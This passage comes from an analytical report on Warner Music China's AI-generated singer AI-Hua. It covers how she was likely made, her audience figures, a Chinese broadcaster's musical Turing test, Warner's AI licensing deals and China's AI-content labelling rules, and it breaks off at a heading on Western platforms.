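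AI-Hua's credits could describe two very different productions. In one, Wu writes the words and a tune, the arrangers build the track in ordinary music software, and the vocal producer programs a synthetic voice syllable by syllable, so AI contributes little beyond the timbre. In the other, Wu gives a song generator a theme and some lines, chooses a result he likes, and has the arrangers and the vocal producer fix it. Wu trained in graphic design, so it is plausible that he had some help with composing, although many good producers are self-taught. The coverage doesn't mention his drafts, the arrangers' project files or the voice before editing, which would show which production is closer to the truth.

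Software almost certainly supplied the sound of the voice, and a person shaped its delivery. AI's share of the words and the beat could range from nothing to a nearly complete first draft.

### Why English?

Wu Zhiqi explains the use of English by its clash with the pictures, which he calls "aesthetic friction". He told China Daily that this would give the character a more complex texture. The newspaper calls the choice non-negotiable for him, though at least one viewer found the English random.

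Better software support for English is unlikely to be the main reason the rap is in English. Developers have had good Chinese singing software for years, and a Chinese director with a record company behind him could have had a Mandarin rap if he had wanted one. China Daily's *AI sets new musical boundaries* reported in 2023 that the streaming service Kugou had an AI singer modelled on the voice of the singer and actress Yang Chaoyue, and had used the technology to imitate late stars such as Teresa Teng.

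English may still have had a practical advantage. Ruoyu Wang's *Analysis of AI Singing Technology Based on Praat Software* compared human singing with AI singing from the Xiaoice system, using Praat, a program for measuring speech sounds. The two differed significantly in pitch handling and articulation, which affected how much emotion the song conveyed. People notice small faults of articulation most easily in their own language, so a Chinese audience might overlook a slightly odd consonant in English that it would notice at once in Mandarin. Wu doesn't mention this advantage, and it wouldn't apply to listeners in London.

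### A month on Hakka

The planned track in Hakka and Spanish posed a harder problem. Wu told China Daily that he worked around it by re-creating the rhythm of Hakka "using English".

Unlike Mandarin, Hakka has many syllables that end abruptly on a p, t or k. "Eight" is *pat* in Hakka and *ba* in Mandarin, and "ten" is *sip* in Hakka and *shi* in Mandarin. English also has many words like this, such as "tap", "cut" and "back", so it can imitate this part of Hakka's rhythm far better than Mandarin can. Wu's remark could mean that he was writing English lyrics that fall into a Hakka pattern, or that he was typing English spellings into the software to make it produce Hakka sounds, a workaround people use when a program lacks a language.

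The software has trouble because it must learn from recordings how each speech sound comes out at a given pitch and length, and between different neighbouring sounds. In an imaginary language with 500 syllables, covering each syllable at 12 pitches and three lengths would require 18,000 combinations. At half a second each, one example of every combination would take two and a half hours of clean solo singing, and ten examples would take 25 hours. Real models can manage with less because they apply what they have learned about one sound to similar ones, but they do this badly for sounds unlike any in their training recordings.

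The recordings also need accurate transcripts, with each syllable matched to its place in the audio. Speech recognition software can do much of this work for English and Mandarin. It is weaker for Hakka, again because there are too few recordings, so people have to do more of the matching by hand. Hakka accents also differ in their tones, the pitch patterns that distinguish one word from another, so a singer from one region may be a poor model for the accent of another.

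Recent research supports the general point that music-generation software does well only with the kind of music its training recordings contain. *QA-MDT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that good music generation needs large amounts of high-quality data, and that many open collections have poor sound or descriptions that don't match it. *SongSong* describes a closer case, a model that generates music for SongCi, lyric poems of the Song dynasty that people once sang. Existing models were mainly made for modern pop and struggled with the older rhythms, so the developers had to build their own dataset. Their model first predicts a melody from the poem, then generates the voice and the accompaniment separately, and finally combines them. Neither study tested Hakka, and SongCi is difficult more because of its style than its pronunciation.

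A model trained without suitable examples tends to produce the closest thing in its training data. People often write Hakka in the same Chinese characters as Mandarin, so a song generator given the character for "eight" will probably sing the Mandarin *ba*. Mistakes in tone are a bigger problem in rap, where the pitch of the voice stays closer to speech and a wrong tone can sound like a different word. In a song with a tune, the melody partly overrides the tones and hides such mistakes.

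Wang Xuan, who heads the composition department at the Communication University of China's school of music and recording arts, made a related criticism to Wen Wei Po. She argues that the "perfect" singing of virtual singers is really an average, without the breaths, vibrato and dialect pronunciation that give life to a human performance. By her reasoning, a little more data might make AI-Hua's Hakka intelligible but still leave it without the accent of any particular place.

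The Spanish half of the track should be much easier, because recorded Spanish songs are plentiful. For the Hakka half, Wu could ask a Hakka speaker to rap the lines and use conversion to change only the timbre. Conversion software can blur unfamiliar sounds, but it takes the rhythm and most of the pronunciation from the recording. Wu spent a month on the problem, which suggests that he was working from typed words, with a voice bank or a song generator. This is only weak evidence about the debut single, which he had already finished and may have made differently.

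## How many people watched, and what did they think?

China Daily reported that AI-Hua's video, released on 12 January 2026, had passed 10 million views "across all platforms" by mid-February. An earlier figure of more than 5 million, whose origin is unclear, was circulating by 29 January. Both figures are round minimums, so they don't show whether the video kept a steady pace. That would be a good sign, because viral videos usually get much of their audience in the first few days. If the actual counts were close to these figures, the video gained roughly 300,000 views a day throughout. But if it already had 7 million views on 29 January and had only just passed 10 million in mid-February, its daily rate had fallen by more than half.

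It is also unclear who added up the views. Bandwagon gives the same figure of 10 million, and Music Business Worldwide was still using it in June. Neither gives its own count or breaks the total down by site, such as YouTube, Bilibili and RedNote. The three reports probably share one source, and Warner or Wu Zhiqi would have been best placed to supply the figure. Without a breakdown by site, nobody outside the project can check the total or tell how much of the audience was outside China, which matters because Warner wants to sell the character abroad.

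### What the numbers count

Sites count views differently. Since March 2025, YouTube has counted a view each time a short vertical clip starts or replays, with no minimum watching time. It applies a stricter test to ordinary videos. If the 10 million views include excerpts posted as short clips, some may have lasted a second or two.

Adding up views across platforms also counts repeat viewers more than once. Ten million views could come from 10 million people who each watched once, or from 2 million who each watched five times. Someone who watched the video on RedNote and again on Bilibili counts twice.

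China Daily gives no number of plays for the song, and views of the video don't show how often people played it on its own. Because the pictures attracted so much of the attention, it is unclear how many people chose to listen to the music without them.

The only number from a streaming service is the "999+" that NetEase Cloud Music displayed on the first day. China Daily says it counted comments, while some other reports say it counted saves, meaning listeners who added the song to their own collections. This kind of display stops counting at 999, so the true figure was at least 1,000 and could have been many times that. If it counted saves, it is better evidence that listeners liked the song, since people save songs they expect to play again. Comments are weaker evidence because one person can post several, and an argument about the English lyrics would raise the count as fast as praise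 would.

Even with these doubts, 10 million is far more than most makers of AI music get. In September, the music trade outlet 音乐先声 reported in *当AI音乐进入“无限供给”时代* (2026) that a Douyin talent search for AI songs and virtual singers had attracted about 28,000 participants and 1.56 billion plays. That is an average of about 56,000 plays per participant, and AI-Hua's one video had about 180 times as many. The typical participant surely got far fewer than the average, because a few hits get most of the plays in any such contest.

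The same article describes one act in the search, a fictional old farmer from north-western China and his three granddaughters, that had a hit with a song its creator had not promoted at all. Listeners began using the farmer's face as their profile picture and writing comments in his character. They had clearly become attached to him as well as to the song, which a view count would not show. Wu Zhiqi hopes for something similar with AI-Hua, but the coverage of her doesn't report anything like it.

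### Praise, and a complaint about English

China Daily quotes two unnamed viewers and doesn't say where they posted. One was glad to see a virtual artist with character, "not the usual cyborg pop doll", and thought she felt like a narrative and more than a gimmick. The other loved the visuals but thought the English singing "feels random", and asked whether an original Chinese song would have been more meaningful.

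Both viewers like the character's look, and the critic objects only to the language, which Wu Zhiqi chose because it would clash with the pictures. China Daily says this clash became one of the most discussed features of the project. At least one viewer noticed the clash, as Wu intended, but found it arbitrary. The praise matches Wu's aims suspiciously well. The newspaper sums up his goal as building AI-Hua "not as a gimmick", which is almost exactly how the admiring viewer put it, though translation could account for the similarity.

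The most specific praise comes from Dadong, the Taihe Music executive. Wang uses his remarks on the beat to discuss AI in songwriting. Dadong also admired the arrangement and the rapping, was struck by how finished and expressive the work was, and is looking forward to what Wu Zhiqi makes next. His opinion carries some weight because he knows the trade and works for a different music company, so he has no obvious reason to flatter Warner. But he had watched the video, so the pictures may have improved his opinion of the sound.

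Trade writers were enthusiastic too, but mostly about the business. Dao Insights called AI-Hua "IP gold" at her launch and reported that she was being billed as China's first virtual idol. Luo Tianyi had a better claim to that title more than 13 years earlier.

The published reactions to AI-Hua's song come from two anonymous viewers and one executive. A reporter who quotes one admirer and one critic is trying to show both sides, so the quotes don't show how many people held each view. A thousand comments from NetEase, sorted by what they praise or criticise, would be much better evidence.

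None of these few reactions includes the most common complaint about AI singers, which is that their singing lacks feeling. Doudou, from VioletZero's team, told Wen Wei Po that her comment section is sharply divided between listeners who hear no feeling in AI singing and others who find their own feelings in the songs. A music fan in the same article says AI can sing beautifully but she rarely senses a real life behind it, and the composer Wang Xuan speaks of "perfect mediocrity". AI-Hua may have escaped this criticism only because so few reactions to her are in print. People may also expect less warmth from a stern heroine who raps than from someone singing a ballad.

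### Can an audience hear the difference?

At a gala about AI in Shanghai on 18 July 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster, China Media Group, held a "musical Turing test" to see whether an audience could tell AI singers from a human one. The test is named after the mathematician Alan Turing, who proposed judging a machine by whether people can tell it from a human in conversation. One human and five AI singers performed in turn. According to the broadcaster's own account, 央视频's *眺望“AI在一起”的万千气象！《2026中国AI盛典》再次邀你“站在光里”* (2026), only 9.76% of the audience identified the human. 央视频's *在“魔盒”里打开“模都”* (2026) adds that 700 people took part.

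The published figure of 9.76% isn't possible with 700 votes, because 68 correct votes would make 9.71% and 69 would make 9.86%. The most likely explanation is that a few people didn't vote, since 68 out of 697 is 9.76%.

When the programme was broadcast in August, 央视新闻's *90%观众没听出是AI唱歌* (2026), a post from the broadcaster's news service, reported that more than 90% of the audience had mistaken AI for a human. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because only one of the six singers was human. If the whole audience had guessed at random, about 83% would have made the same mistake.

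The audience did worse than random guessing, which would give 16.7% correct answers, or about 117 out of 700. The standard deviation is √(700 × 1/6 × 5/6), or about 10, so the real result of roughly 68 is almost five standard deviations too low, which is very unlikely to be luck. If the listeners had heard no difference between the six singers, they should have come close to 117. They must have noticed differences and drawn the wrong conclusion, so at least one AI singer seemed more human to them than the human did. 央视频 points to breaths, slides between notes and changes of emotion in the AI voices. A very polished professional could lose to such a voice if people take small imperfections as a sign that a singer is human.

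The calculation assumes that people voted independently. In a hall, they may hear one another whisper or gasp, and if a few hundred followed the same hint, a result this low would be less surprising.

A larger weakness is that the test had only one human singer. The result might have been 30% or 60% with another singer or song. Neither account names the AI singers, explains how the organisers picked the human or gives the number of votes for each performer. The vote counts would be especially useful. If most people chose the same AI singer, that would suggest one voice was very convincing, while an even spread over all five would suggest that people generally struggle to tell AI from human singing. A better test would use a dozen human and a dozen AI singers, play each to different listeners in random order, and ask about each one separately.

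It is also uncertain whether the audience judged by ear alone. 新浪剧评社's *2026中国AI盛典在线直播* (2026) says that it did, and that the AI singers passed if more than 30% of the audience answered wrongly. But the article is labelled as AI-written and misnames the expert on stage, who was Li Xiaobing, head of music AI at the Central Conservatory of Music. If the 30% rule is correct, the AI singers could hardly fail. Even if half the audience truly recognised the human and the other half guessed, about 42% would answer wrongly.

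The organisers had a reason to want a pass. 上海市徐汇区新型工业化推进办公室's *联合制作合同*, the production contract between a Shanghai district office and the broadcaster, describes the gala as a publicity event for the AI industry that should show off the achievements of China and Shanghai. This isn't evidence of cheating, but organisers of such an event would naturally choose the best AI recordings they could get.

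The result makes it believable that good AI singing can fool an ordinary audience for the length of a song. It has little bearing on AI-Hua, because her listeners don't have to guess whether she is AI. Her name has "AI" in it, and the two viewers in China Daily were arguing about whether they liked her.

### Yuri's year and AI-Hua's

The best comparison for AI-Hua is Yuri, who appeared in June 2025. China Daily's *Turning to AI for inspiration* (2026) reported on her career in October, and Wen Wei Po's December survey of AI singers has figures for two others.

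| Singer | Reported audience | Date of report | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Hua | More than 10 million views of one video | February 2026 | China Daily |
| Yuri | More than 11 million streams of "Surreal"; nearly 800,000 followers | October 2026 | China Daily |
| VioletZero | More than 100 million plays in total | December 2026 | Wen Wei Po |
| Datouzhen | More than 500 million plays in total; more than 1.3 million followers on Douyin | December 2026 | Wen Wei Po |

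AI-Hua's total covers one month and Yuri's covers about 16, but this doesn't show that AI-Hua is more popular. China Daily gives views for AI-Hua and streams for Yuri, and it doesn't say whether Yuri's streams include her video. New releases also tend to get much of their audience early, so a fair comparison would use each singer's first month.

The other two singers' much larger totals come from far more material. VioletZero has released more than ten original songs and over a hundred covers, so her 100 million plays average less than a million per song. AI-Hua's one video got more than ten times that average. Datouzhen's covers also had the advantage of familiar songs.

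Yuri's 800,000 followers may be the strongest sign of interest in the table, because people follow an account to see more from it. None of the coverage gives a follower count for AI-Hua.

The success of "Surreal" also brought Yuri sponsorship from a well-known outdoor brand, according to Wen Wei Po, and her creator, Zhao Hanqing, says several leading brands have since made approaches. China Daily mentions partnerships in gaming, technology and fashion, and writes that she is "believed to be" the first generative singer with such deals, without attributing the claim. She has released at least one more single, "追光" ("Chasing the Light"), and a Beijing district has issued her an official digital-avatar certificate.

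On 11 September 2026 she gave a concert in Shanghai to an audience of thousands. She sang alone and with the folk duo The Landlord's Cat, a children's choir and traditional musicians, and she talked with the audience between songs. Zhao says that the AI behind Yuri produced many of the conversations and staging ideas, some of which surprised his team. If so, a generated singer connected to a model that can respond on the spot can do some of what an avatar performer such as KONG does. The size of the crowd may overstate her popularity, because the concert was part of an art festival at a technology conference, and some of the audience may have come for the festival or for the human musicians. The festival's producer, Zhang Youhong, called the event an "experiment".

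There is no report of AI-Hua releasing a second single, giving a concert or signing a brand deal between her January debut and early December 2026. Bandwagon and Music Business Worldwide refer to her "tracks" but name only one. In September, 音乐先声 listed her with Yuri among the AI singers who were becoming known to the general public, but it mentioned no new work by her. The press has not mentioned the song in Hakka and Spanish since Wu Zhiqi described it to China Daily in February. She may have appeared in short clips on Instagram or RedNote that journalists did not cover.

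Warner and Wu Zhiqi may not have given up, despite the silence. Wu revised the first video for months, and other makers work similarly. SP, the producer behind a rapping Monkey King called Lil Wukong, told 音乐先声 that he can complete a work in a week or two, but that there is no limit to how long it takes to make one he is happy with. He finished some songs long ago but keeps remaking their videos as better models come out. Kling 4.0 arrived in October with improvements aimed at fight scenes, which would give Wu a good reason to redo some shots.

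A long gap is still risky for a new character. Doudou says AI singers have proved that people are willing to listen, but not that they will keep paying. AI-Hua has released too little to tell whether her viewers would even come back for a second video.

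## Was AI-Hua Warner's first virtual artist, and why does the company want them?

AI-Hua wasn't Warner's first virtual artist, even in China. In April 2021 Warner founded Whet Records, a China-based company for Asian dance music, and later that year Whet signed Ha Jiang, a virtual idol and fashion influencer with more than 100,000 followers. The city of Shanghai had hired her to promote safe driving. In Music Business Worldwide's *This virtual artist just inked a major record deal in China*, Jon Serbin, who ran both Whet and Warner Music Greater China, called the deal the first of its kind by a major record company in Asia.

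Serbin insisted that signing Ha Jiang wasn't a novelty and promised to pair her with "amazing songwriters and producers". He didn't explain where her singing voice would come from, and said that people in this business don't usually talk about the teams behind virtual idols. It is unclear how far the plan got, but when Music Business Worldwide looked back at Warner's virtual artists in June 2026, it mentioned her signing and no records.

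Warner Music Central Europe followed in 2023 with Noonoouri, a digital character by the designer Joerg Zuber. Her single "Dominoes", made with the DJ Alle Farben, used a real singer's voice altered with AI software. AceShowbiz's headline, *Noonoonuri, First AI Music Act Signed by Major Label*, calls her an AI act, but the article quotes Warner as saying she is "not AI-generated" and that people wrote and recorded the song. The songwriters and musicians were to get royalties and publishing rights as for any other record. Wang counts Noonoouri as Warner's first virtual singer, which overlooks Ha Jiang.

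If cartoons count, Warner's history with virtual acts goes back further. Gorillaz, a band of four drawn musicians, released their first album through Parlophone in 2001, and Warner bought Parlophone in 2013.

AI-Hua was not China's first virtual idol, since Luo Tianyi came before her. Dao Insights repeated the claim that she was, though the same article mentioned China's "long-running virtual singer ecosystem". She wasn't China's first AI-generated singer either, because Yuri debuted seven months earlier. She may well be the first AI-generated singer that Warner launched. Dao Insights comes close to saying this when it calls her the company's "first big push into AI artists".

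| Act | Start with Warner | Pictures | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ha Jiang | 2021 | Digital character, method not described | Not described |
| Noonoouri | 2023 | Digital character, "not AI-generated" according to Warner | A real singer's, altered with AI |
| AI-Hua | January 2026 | Generative AI | Synthetic, edited by a vocal producer |
| KONG and other Dream Maker acts | June 2026 | Avatar driven by motion capture | A human performer, live |

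Even the narrower claim is an inference from a few known cases. Warner operates in more than 70 countries and runs ADA, which serves independent musicians, so a little-known AI act could have released music through Warner earlier.

### From lawsuits to licences

Wang says Warner changed its mind about AI. In April 2023 the company opposed AI music on copyright grounds, just as covers imitating Stefanie Sun's voice were spreading in China. Five months later it signed Noonoouri, and Wang suggests that the covers' popularity may have been the reason. This is doubtful, because Zuber wrote when "Dominoes" came out that he had worked on the music project for two years. The project therefore began well before the covers, although Warner may have joined late. Objecting to unauthorised copies is also consistent with releasing a record whose writers get paid.

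In June 2024 the Recording Industry Association of America, acting for Warner, Universal and Sony, sued the song generators Suno and Udio, accusing them of training their software on copyrighted recordings without permission. According to SiliconANGLE's *Warner Music inks Suno deal amid cooling tensions over AI-generated music* (2025), the record companies alleged infringement on an "almost unimaginable scale" and a plan to "saturate the market", and asked for an injunction.

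Warner settled both cases within a week in November 2025. On 19 November Warner Music Group (2025) announced that Udio would build a subscription service on licensed music. Users would be able to make remixes, covers and new songs with the voices of artists who opt in, and Udio would credit and pay those artists. The agreement covers Warner's recordings and its publishing business, which handles the rights in the songs themselves. Within about a day Warner had also signed deals with two more AI music firms, Klay and Stability AI, according to Music Business Worldwide's *WMG generated $1.87bn in calendar Q3 2025* (2025).

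The Suno settlement followed on 25 November. Suno promised to launch licensed models in 2026 and retire its existing ones. Free users would no longer be able to download their songs, and subscribers would have a monthly download limit but could pay for more. Suno also bought Songkick, a concert-listing service, from Warner. Warner Music Group (2025) says that artists and songwriters decide whether new AI songs may use their names, images, likenesses, voices and compositions. That list doesn't include the use of their recordings to train the software, so it is unclear whether artists can refuse that.

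The download limits protect a record company's older business. A song that stays on Suno can't easily reach Spotify, where it would compete with Warner's artists for listeners and a share of subscription money.

Suno kept its main promise on 9 September 2026 by launching a set of models called v6 and retiring the old ones. Its product chief, Jack Brody, said Suno had trained v6 from scratch, partly on music licensed from Warner and other partners, and without data from Universal or Sony. Both companies were still suing Suno over its earlier models, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music, BMG* (2026), published the same day.

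### How much is the licensing worth?

Robert Kyncl, Warner's chief executive, told staff in a note that the company's artists and songwriters would share in the revenue from Suno's more than two million paying subscribers. In the note, quoted in Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026), he presents this as a new kind of income, earned when people make music as well as when they listen to it. Brody wouldn't disclose the financial terms. Warner's finance chief, Armin Zerza, has said only that the payment varies with consumption, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno's revenue opportunity, $1.65bn M&A spending power, and TikTok*.

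By a rough calculation, Suno subscriptions would add little to Warner's revenue. Complete Music Update's *Warner Music's Robert Kyncl is betting the company on an AI future* puts the average subscription at $12.50 a month, or $300 million a year from two million people. Suppose Suno passed on 30% of that to all rights holders and Warner received a third of that share. Warner would get $30 million a year. In November, Lind (2026) reported in *The Biz* that Warner's revenue had passed $2 billion in a single quarter for the first time in 2026. Four quarters at that level make $8 billion, so the Suno money would add less than 0.4%. The two percentages used to estimate Warner's share are invented, but even if Suno gave Warner half its subscription revenue, the addition would be under 2%.

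Kyncl expects more than this. He told investors in August that AI licences would contribute "materially" to the growth of subscription income in the financial year that began in October 2026, with Udio, Klay and Stability AI adding to Suno. Growth is smaller than revenue, so a modest sum can be material to it. As part of his longer-term case, he argues that people spend about $0.25 an hour on recorded music and $5 an hour on games because games are interactive. Complete Music Update finds the evidence for his case increasingly shaky on close inspection. The comparison proves little by itself, since people pay for games for many reasons, few of which apply to typing a request for a song.

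Besides selling these licences, Warner is trying to find out where AI companies use its music. On 10 June 2026 Warner Music Group (2026) announced that it would buy Sureel AI, a firm whose software breaks a recording into components and traces how AI models use them. Kyncl said that AI made "the human provenance of music more important than ever". According to ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026), Warner, Universal and Sony proposed in July that global charts accept a song only if people mainly created it, any AI tool used to make it was licensed, and nobody had manipulated its streaming numbers.

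AI-Hua's single would be an awkward case under these rules. Its human credits might satisfy the first condition, but the software used to make the music is still unknown. Suno's licensed models appeared eight months after her debut, so a draft made with Suno in 2025 would have come from a model Warner had sued over. There is no evidence that Wu Zhiqi used Suno, but Warner would need to know what he used before it could judge the single by the standard it wants for other records.

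Warner's position has been more consistent than Wang's account suggests. The company objects to AI that uses its music without permission or payment, and it does business with AI firms that get permission and pay. Lofai Lo, its president for Asia-Pacific, took the same position in Macau on 2 December 2026. *The music industry is slowly making peace with AI* (Ang, 2026) quotes his demand that everybody respect "the value of music" and that the economics of deals reflect it.

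### Three thousand singers with people behind them

Two days after the Sureel announcement, Warner Music China made a much bigger move into virtual artists, in partnership with the agency Dream Maker. Dream Maker says that it has more than 3,000 virtual singers and that their videos have had over 10 billion views. That averages about 3.3 million views per singer, a third of what AI-Hua's one video drew. A few stars such as KONG probably account for much of the total, and the count of singers may include characters who no longer perform.

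Under the deal of 12 June 2026, Warner helps plan and produce the music, distributes it, markets it, manages the performers and supports live shows. Human artists who work with Warner will also be able to appear on the virtual singers' tracks. In 2021, Serbin had suggested a similar collaboration, a duet between Ha Jiang and another Whet artist.

Radio Facts' *Warner Music China Bets on Virtual Artists With Dream Maker Deal* contrasts the deal with AI-generated music, and nearly everything about the business is indeed different because people perform as Dream Maker's avatars. Each new Dream Maker character needs another performer, and a two-hour livestream takes two hours of that person's work. But the performer can take a request, tease a regular viewer or thank somebody by name. Viewers of Chinese livestreams buy virtual gifts for the performer, which bring in money immediately. AI-Hua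 needs no performer, but Wu Zhiqi has to do more generating and editing for every extra minute of her.

A performer can also leave, and if Dream Maker gave KONG to someone else, regular viewers would probably notice within minutes because they know the voice and the jokes. Warner and the agency promise "ethical safeguards at the heart of all their projects" to protect human talent, but the published terms don't explain what these are. A useful safeguard would specify who may keep using a performer's voice and recorded movements after the performer leaves, and whether anyone may train an AI model on them. Without such a rule, someone could use a few years of livestreams to make an AI-generated KONG.

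All three major music companies have now invested in virtual artists, and Sony's Japanese company runs an agency for them, VEE. Warner's choice of Dream Maker as a partner in June suggests that it doesn't see AI-generated singers as the only future, or even the main one. Warner may also have chosen Dream Maker because it had a large roster ready, while making a second AI-Hua would require another director as patient as Wu.

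### Owning a singer

Dao Insights makes an enthusiastic commercial case for AI-Hua, calling her "pure, controllable IP". It argues that a digital band never splits up, and that a digital singer can perform in many languages, change on command and never retire. It also considers China a good testing ground because audiences there are used to virtual idols, and expects martial arts to help her abroad.

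Ownership is the strongest argument for virtual artists. A record company usually controls a human singer's recordings, but the singer keeps her face and voice and can take them to a competitor when the contract ends. The owner of a virtual singer keeps everything, including the right to put her in a game or on a T-shirt. But AI-Hua's owner could be Wu Zhiqi, who designed her. If he kept the rights and licensed only the recordings, he can take her elsewhere, and Warner depends on him much as it depends on any gifted songwriter. Warner may not own the characters of the agency Dream Maker either, since nothing in the announced terms transfers them.

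Most of the languages are still only planned. Each new one requires a new vocal, the director has to redo any close shot in which the lips no longer match, and someone who knows the language has to check the words.

Wen Wei Po reports that AI singers appeal to brands because they carry no risk of *tafang* ("the house has collapsed"), Chinese fans' word for a scandal that ruins a star. AI-Hua can't drive drunk or evade tax, but the people who design a virtual artist can still cause a scandal. In August 2022 Capitol Records, part of Universal, signed the virtual rapper FN Meka and dropped him within days, after critics attacked the character as a racist caricature. Avatars played by real people carry a further risk, because fans may object to how the performers are treated. In the same year, fans of the Chinese virtual group A-SOUL revolted over claims that its owners overworked and underpaid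 the woman behind one of its members.

A generated singer is probably safer than either, if someone sensible checks the lyrics and pictures before release. She also adds a risk that human singers don't, because a real singer may recognise her own voice in the generated one.

### Where the money comes from

Wen Wei Po's December report on AI singers divides their income into three parts. The first is a share of membership fees and bonuses for plays from streaming and video sites. The second, which the newspaper calls the fastest-growing, is what brands pay for advertising, endorsements and custom songs. The third combines income from licensing the character with a share of the money spent on promoting music.

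Accounts like Datouzhen earn mainly from the first layer. Their operators keep costs very low, post often and run many accounts at once. The newspaper's example of the second layer is Yuri, who has an outdoor-brand sponsorship. Its example of the third is VioletZero, but her team leader, Doudou, says the account earns mostly from the sites' creator bonuses and from music promotion. Headphone and instrument makers have offered VioletZero advertising work, but the team has held back to concentrate on the songs. So none of the newspaper's examples earns a significant income from licensing a character, which "living IP" is supposed to make possible.

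Even streaming income is less secure than it sounds. Wang explains that Tencent Music, which owns QQ Music and Kugou, pays nothing for AI works submitted through its normal channels for musicians. Creators have to use a separate AI channel and pay a release fee to qualify for bonuses based on plays. These bonuses are not royalties, so Tencent can presumably change them more freely. It is unclear whether Tencent would treat a Warner release with human credits as AI music.

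Live shows may become a fourth source. In June 2026 a development zone in Beijing started a pilot scheme that lets approved digital performers give commercial shows, and Yuri received the first permit, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Digital Humans Now Permitted for Commercial Shows* (2026). Nobody has reported a permit for AI-Hua.

The most attractive number in Wen Wei Po's report is a gross margin of up to 70% for AI music as a whole, well above that of live performance or traditional record distribution. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of making and delivering a product. At 70%, a company that takes in 100 yuan has 70 left to cover marketing, offices and other overheads before it makes a profit.

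The newspaper attributes the 70% margin to "industry data" without naming a source, and describes it as a level the sector can reach, so the typical margin may be lower. The sector also includes faceless accounts, which can produce a cover in an afternoon, while AI-Hua's debut took months of revision and a small music team. Her margin also depends on whether Wu's time is counted as a cost. If he worked unpaid until Warner got involved, the accounts could show a high margin even if he earned very little.

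Neither Warner nor Wu Zhiqi appears to have published AI-Hua's contract or earnings, and the reports on her give no advance, royalty rate, budget or income. Streaming services are often estimated to pay about $0.004 per play. At that rate, the 10 million views of her debut video would have earned $40,000, which is a rough upper limit because video views generally pay less than paid streams. Warner's record quarter brought in 50,000 times as much. To supply 1% of such a quarter at the same rate, AI-Hua would need 5 billion streams in three months, half of what Dream Maker claims for 3,000 singers over their whole careers.

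So the debut's value to Warner depends on what might follow, such as brand deals, a game or a series, rather than on streaming income. Those need people who care about the character. Li Qiangjun of iFlytek Music told Wen Wei Po that the special value of human artists is the bond they form with fans as both grow older, which he thinks algorithms can hardly reproduce. He says the hardest task for an original virtual singer is to convince an audience that an invented figure has a past and is still growing. His company has had a virtual singer, Luya, since 2022, so he has no obvious reason to play down the business.

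Zhuang Hesen, a sound artist who also sells audio equipment, made a similar point to Wang about AI covers. He said they sound fresh at first, but listeners tire of them because what they love in a singer is the person. His argument is less convincing for characters. Hatsune Miku has kept her fans for almost two decades with no person behind her, partly because those fans write her songs and draw her pictures, so in a way she belongs to them. KONG's audience can talk to him, while AI-Hua's viewers have only one finished film, so Doudou's doubt about whether people will keep paying applies to her more than to most.

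A record company can accept these odds because most of the human artists it signs never earn back what it spends on them either, and a few successes pay for the rest. One generated single is a small risk by comparison, and Warner gains some experience with the technology even if AI-Hua never records again. Failure would matter more to Wu Zhiqi, who has only the one virtual singer and has put far more of his time into her.

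## Which rules on labelling, copyright and voices apply?

China made AI labelling compulsory on 1 September 2025, early enough to cover both AI-Hua's demo, posted that month, and the finished video. Four agencies, including China's internet regulator (the Cyberspace Administration of China), issued the labelling measures. A mandatory national standard detailing the labels took effect the same day, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China’s AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025).

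The measures, translated in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), require visible and embedded marks. A video needs a conspicuous notice on its opening screen or beside the player. A sound file needs a spoken notice, a sound signal or a notice in the app that plays it. The embedded mark goes in the file's metadata, the descriptive data at the head of the file. It records that the content is AI-generated, which service made it and a reference number.

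The national standard requires text labels in a video to be at least 5% as high as the shorter side of the picture, which is 54 pixels in a 1920 × 1080 frame. An opening notice must stay up for at least two seconds. The sound signal is a short-long, short-short rhythm, which is Morse code for "AI".

### Who has to mark AI-Hua's video?

Kuaishou, which provides Kling, has to embed the mark in every file. Its duty to add a visible mark is narrower, because the measures refer to China's 2023 rules on "deep synthesis", the regulator's term for generated or altered media. Those rules require a visible mark where a service could confuse or mislead the public. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), a guide from the law firm Han Kun, lists virtual-idol applications among the services that the 2023 rules may cover. Kuaishou could argue that nobody would mistake a heroine under a painted pink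 sky for a real person. It may also supply a file without a visible mark if the user asks, its terms explain the user's duties, and it keeps a log for at least six months.

Anyone who posts generated content on a Chinese platform must declare it and use the platform's labelling function, whether or not the content could fool anybody. For AI-Hua, this duty falls on Wu or Warner, depending on whose account uploaded the video.

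The platform then chooses between three notices:

| What the platform finds | Notice it must show |
|---|---|
| An embedded mark in the file | The content is AI-generated |
| No embedded mark, but the uploader declares AI | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but the platform detects signs of AI | The content is suspected of being AI-generated |

A film like AI-Hua's could easily end up in the middle row, because a file exported from an editing program may not keep Kling's metadata from the separate clips. An uploader who honestly discloses the use of AI would then get a notice that the film "may be" AI-generated, even though it certainly is. The measures forbid malicious removal of the marks, but losing them in an ordinary export is probably not malicious.

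Much therefore depends on the uploader's honesty. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* reports an official's explanation that, to keep costs manageable, the regulator did not make detection compulsory and combined users' declarations with checks by platforms. By early September 2025, platforms including RedNote and Douyin had introduced measures to comply, according to Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025).

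The published accounts of AI-Hua describe no AI notice on any of her releases. The only signs of AI they mention are her name and the "Kling AI Creator" credit in the video's description. An attentive viewer could infer from these that she is AI-generated, but neither is the conspicuous notice that the measures require. RedNote or Bilibili may well show a proper but unreported notice beside the video.

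The song needs its own notice if AI made the voice. Gou Bocheng, a lawyer at Kangda, told Wen Wei Po that anyone who publishes AI-generated audio must mark it as such, so that the public doesn't think a real singer took part. This duty probably covers AI-Hua's synthetic voice. It might not if the voice came from an old-style voice bank that only joins recorded fragments, since the measures cover content made "using AI technology" and such a program arguably uses none.

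The consequences of breaking the measures are less clear, because they contain no penalties of their own and refer regulators to other laws. *AIGC标识义务的检视与定位*, a Chinese law article, criticises the measures for overlapping duties, uneven standards and a lack of remedies. It also finds that a missing notice is hard to link to liability for infringement.

### YouTube, Apple Music and Spotify

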